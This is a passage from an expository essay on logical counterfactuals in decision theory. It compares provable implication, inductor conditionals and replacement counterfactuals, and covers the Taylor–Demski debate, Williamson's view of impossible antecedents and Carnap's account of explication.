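- **Judging an agent from outside.** An auditor knows that the program took the 10 and wants to know whether it missed something better.
- **Predicting from evidence.** An engineer was sure that the program would return 10, but finds a receipt for 5 dollars. The engineer has to decide what to believe about the code, the machine and the receipt.

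The engineer may reasonably think, "If it returned 5, I have misread the code." This conditional doesn't help the auditor, and it gives the program no basis for choosing between the amounts.

The notions discussed so far are suited to different jobs:

| Notion | Guiding a choice | Judging from outside | Predicting from evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable implication | works in simple universes if the agent searches best-first or plays chicken | fails if PA refutes the action, and can seem wrong even if it doesn't | reliable, because PA is sound |
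| Inductor conditional | works with exploration, unless the world treats exploratory actions differently | reflects what the inductor has learned, not necessarily what the agent missed | its natural use |
| Replacement | requires knowing which part of the universe is the agent | works if every program that takes the action gets the same result | ignores what the action reveals about the agent |

The chicken rule has no row of its own because it changes the agent instead of defining a conditional. It helps an agent use provable implication to make a choice, but as we saw with third-person counterfactuals, it does not help an observer judge a program that lacks the rule.

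Some of the apparent disagreement between the accounts disappears once we separate these jobs. Someone who rejects provable implication as a way of judging agents does not contradict someone who uses it to build them. The ordinary meaning of "if" does not require one conditional to do all three jobs.

But theories of choice do include claims about how the jobs are related. Under EDT, an agent should choose with the same conditional expectations it uses to predict. Defenders of CDT disagree, because an action can be evidence of something it does not affect. Demski's betting argument is meant to show that an agent should choose and predict with the same expectations. So there is still a substantive question about which conditional should guide a choice when different conditionals lead to different actions. The answer matters in Newcomb's problem and Troll Bridge, but not in the 5-and-10 problem.

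### Giving up the question or changing the code

Jessica Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) rejects the idea of a fixed program returning a different output and considers two ways to do without it. On the view Taylor calls counterfactual nonrealism, there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. But before acting, the agent is uncertain what it will do. It can use material conditionals to consider what each action would guarantee, then choose the best action. Taylor describes proof-based UDT as basically this approach.

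These conditionals are useful only until someone knows which action the agent takes, and an observer with more computing power may know this before the agent has chosen. Taylor therefore sees a kind of relativism in nonrealism, which can guide an agent's choice but makes it hard for other agents to evaluate that choice. Taylor also thinks nonrealism would probably need the chicken rule, and would then have trouble with the Troll Bridge problem.

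Demski replied that he too had moved somewhat away from nonrealism, but that material conditionals were a poor way to formulate it. One of his reasons is the "happy dance problem". Suppose an agent is considering a policy of dancing if it gets bad news, and represents this as the material conditional "bad news → dance". Suppose also that bad news has a probability of 50%, and that the agent would normally dance in response to it only 1% of the time. The conditional is always true when there is no bad news, but rarely true when there is. If the agent updates on it, the probability of bad news falls to 0.005 / 0.505, or about 1%, so planning to dance looks like an excellent way to prevent bad news.

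Taylor answered that the agent should update on the news before it considers dancing. The agent then learns from the conditional only that it will dance. Demski accepted that this avoids the problem but still thought it suggested the material conditional was the wrong tool. He preferred conditional probability, treated as a basic notion instead of a ratio of two probabilities. He claimed that an agent using it could handle both the 5-and-10 problem and Troll Bridge.

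Taylor favours the other view, that an agent with a different policy would have had different source code. According to Taylor, this makes the chicken rule unnecessary, because a spurious proof relies on the fact that a particular program returns X, and an agent that did Y would not be running that program.

Demski objected that this only moves the difficulty further back, because different code would conflict with facts about how the programmers wrote it. Taylor accepted that the programmers would have written something else, and that the differences would continue back to, for example, a different random event, initial condition or law of physics. The resulting world may be very unlike ours, but it isn't contradictory.

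Demski doubted that such worlds are a good guide to action. He worried, as we saw earlier, that agents who take the 5 despite long experience might mostly live in worlds where doing so usually pays 100. He later extended this worry to a series of possible agents with exceptions built into their code. The Nth agent takes the 5 if it has had at least N turns and has taken the 5 at most 1/N of the time. If about a tenth of these agents live in worlds with very high rewards, we should expect to find one of them by around N = 10.

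If the real agent takes the 5 less than about 10% of the time, it could still be this lucky agent, provided it takes the 5 now. Taking the 5 therefore looks attractive, and the agent never learns to take the 10 more than about 90% of the time. Demski admitted he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, because Taylor had not given an exact decision procedure.

Taylor repeated that it is stranger to keep a perfect optimiser's code fixed and suppose it takes the 5, and added that it is easier to imagine the agent having a different goal or not maximising anything. Demski found the view more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in the repeated problem.

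Taylor concedes that it is underdetermined which other program the agent would have had, though in most decision problems the choice doesn't matter. One reader suggested making the smallest possible change, by copying the original code and adding an exception for the present case. Taylor accepted this as one way to develop the view, but had also told Demski that inserting special cases can be "stupid" in a way that a troll could punish.

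The disagreement between Taylor and Demski is more than verbal. Even if they stopped using the word "counterfactual", they could still disagree about whether an agent designed on Taylor's principles would learn to take the 10. Someone who wrote down a full decision procedure could test this.

### Whether counterfactuals can justify only each other

Another participant in these discussions argues that one can justify counterfactuals only by appealing to more counterfactuals. A natural reason to think an agent needs them is that it would choose badly without them, and a natural reason to prefer one notion over another is that agents using it would earn more. Both reasons are themselves counterfactuals. The circularity we found in optimality theorems is an example of this problem.

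The problem also arises outside decision theory. Anyone who says that an experiment could refute a theory is making a claim about what the experiment would show, even if nobody runs it. The participant concludes that counterfactuals are too basic to make sense from the outside, and that social convention partly determines which ones we accept.

Circularity does not make all counterfactuals equally good. We also have to use logic to defend logic. An agent can at least use its own counterfactuals to test whether it would do well to keep using them. The advantage of committing in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem counts against CDT by its own standard, although a defender can say this shows only that the predictor rewards irrational agents. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because any notion of counterfactuals that always approves of the agents using it will pass.

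The argument also conflates replacement counterfactuals with logical ones. "If the programmer had installed a different agent, it would have earned more" is a replacement counterfactual. It describes something that could have happened, so it is not in doubt in the way a logical counterfactual is.

### Impossible suppositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines counterfactuals as conditionals about hypothetical possibilities. "If A() had returned 5" does not describe a possibility if A() provably returns 10. Philosophers disagree about whether a conditional with such an antecedent can ever be false.

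Timothy Williamson holds that all counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are trivially true. In one of his examples, someone answers 11 when asked for 5 + 7. It seems false that this person would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps, 0 would be 1, so a person who gave 0 right answers would also have given 1. Williamson suggests that we go wrong because we rely on a rule of thumb that works for possible antecedents. The rule is to reject the claim that something would not have happened if we accept that it would have.

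Daniel Nolan, Francesco Berto and others think that some counterfactuals with impossible antecedents are false. Nolan's example is about Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle with a ruler and compass, which is impossible. It seems plainly false that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would have cared.

To allow for this, one can add impossible worlds to the usual closest-worlds semantics. In some of them, 5 + 7 is 13 but 5 + 6 is still 11, so Williamson's chain of steps fails. Claims about A() can also be non-trivial, because there can be an impossible world in which A() returns 5, U() returns 5, and the contradiction has no further effects.

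But there are also impossible worlds in which A() returns 5 and U() returns 0. To get the right answer, we need a reason to count these worlds as more distant, and a natural one seems to be that they break a line of U() needlessly. The twin programs A() and B() are a harder case. A defender of UDT will say that the closest world is one in which both return 5, while a causal decision theorist will choose a world in which only A() does. Impossible worlds let the two sides state their disagreement in the same terms, but they still need to agree on how to measure closeness.

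Someone who accepts Williamson's view can still build an agent that assigns a number to each action and takes the action with the highest number, but they will deny that the numbers represent non-trivial facts about what would have happened. The view matters more to an auditor who asks what the program missed, because it makes every answer trivially true.

### Choosing a conditional by its role or its usefulness

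The philosopher Andrew Bacon has proposed that the role in deliberation picks out one conditional. On this approach, we can identify that conditional by asking which one should guide a rational agent's choice, without first defining "would have".

This would explain how people with different definitions can have a real disagreement. Defenders of CDT and EDT would both be trying to identify the conditional that plays this role, just as two detectives with different suspects can be looking for the same murderer. But the role can pick out a conditional only once it is settled what rational agents do, which the two sides dispute.

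Even if the parties agreed on the role of logical counterfactuals, that might not determine every answer, because an agent that takes $10 over $5 makes the same choice whether it values the $5 option at $5 or at $0.

*The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* defends a much simpler candidate. Following the philosopher Keith DeRose, it treats "If I leave at 4" and "If I left at 4" as the same kind of conditional. On this view, the second form draws attention to the possibility that the speaker won't leave at 4, perhaps because they have already decided against it. This account fits an agent that has not yet settled what to do, like the one in Taylor's nonrealism, but it does not by itself solve the problem of an agent that can prove what it will do.

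Rudolf Carnap suggested a different approach to vague concepts. When we replace one, he thought, the new concept should be close enough to ordinary use, exact, fruitful and, if possible, simple. We should not ask whether its definition is true. One of his examples was the zoologists' concept of a fish, which excludes whales. Chalmers uses the same animals to illustrate a verbal dispute. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that a whale is a fish, though he knows that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael need not be wrong about any biological fact, but zoologists can say more that is true of all fish if they leave out whales.

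On Carnap's approach, we could use a different definition for each job. Provable implication is exact and easy to prove theorems about. The inductor conditional is useful to an agent that has to act before it can find a proof. Replacement is convenient for comparing programs. An optimality theorem would then be evidence that a definition is useful, and we would not need a squeezing argument to show that the definition captures an existing notion.

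People can disagree about what makes a definition of logical counterfactuals useful. The most useful definition recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the measure is agents' average earnings, but taking both if the measure is how much each choice adds to what is already in the opaque box.
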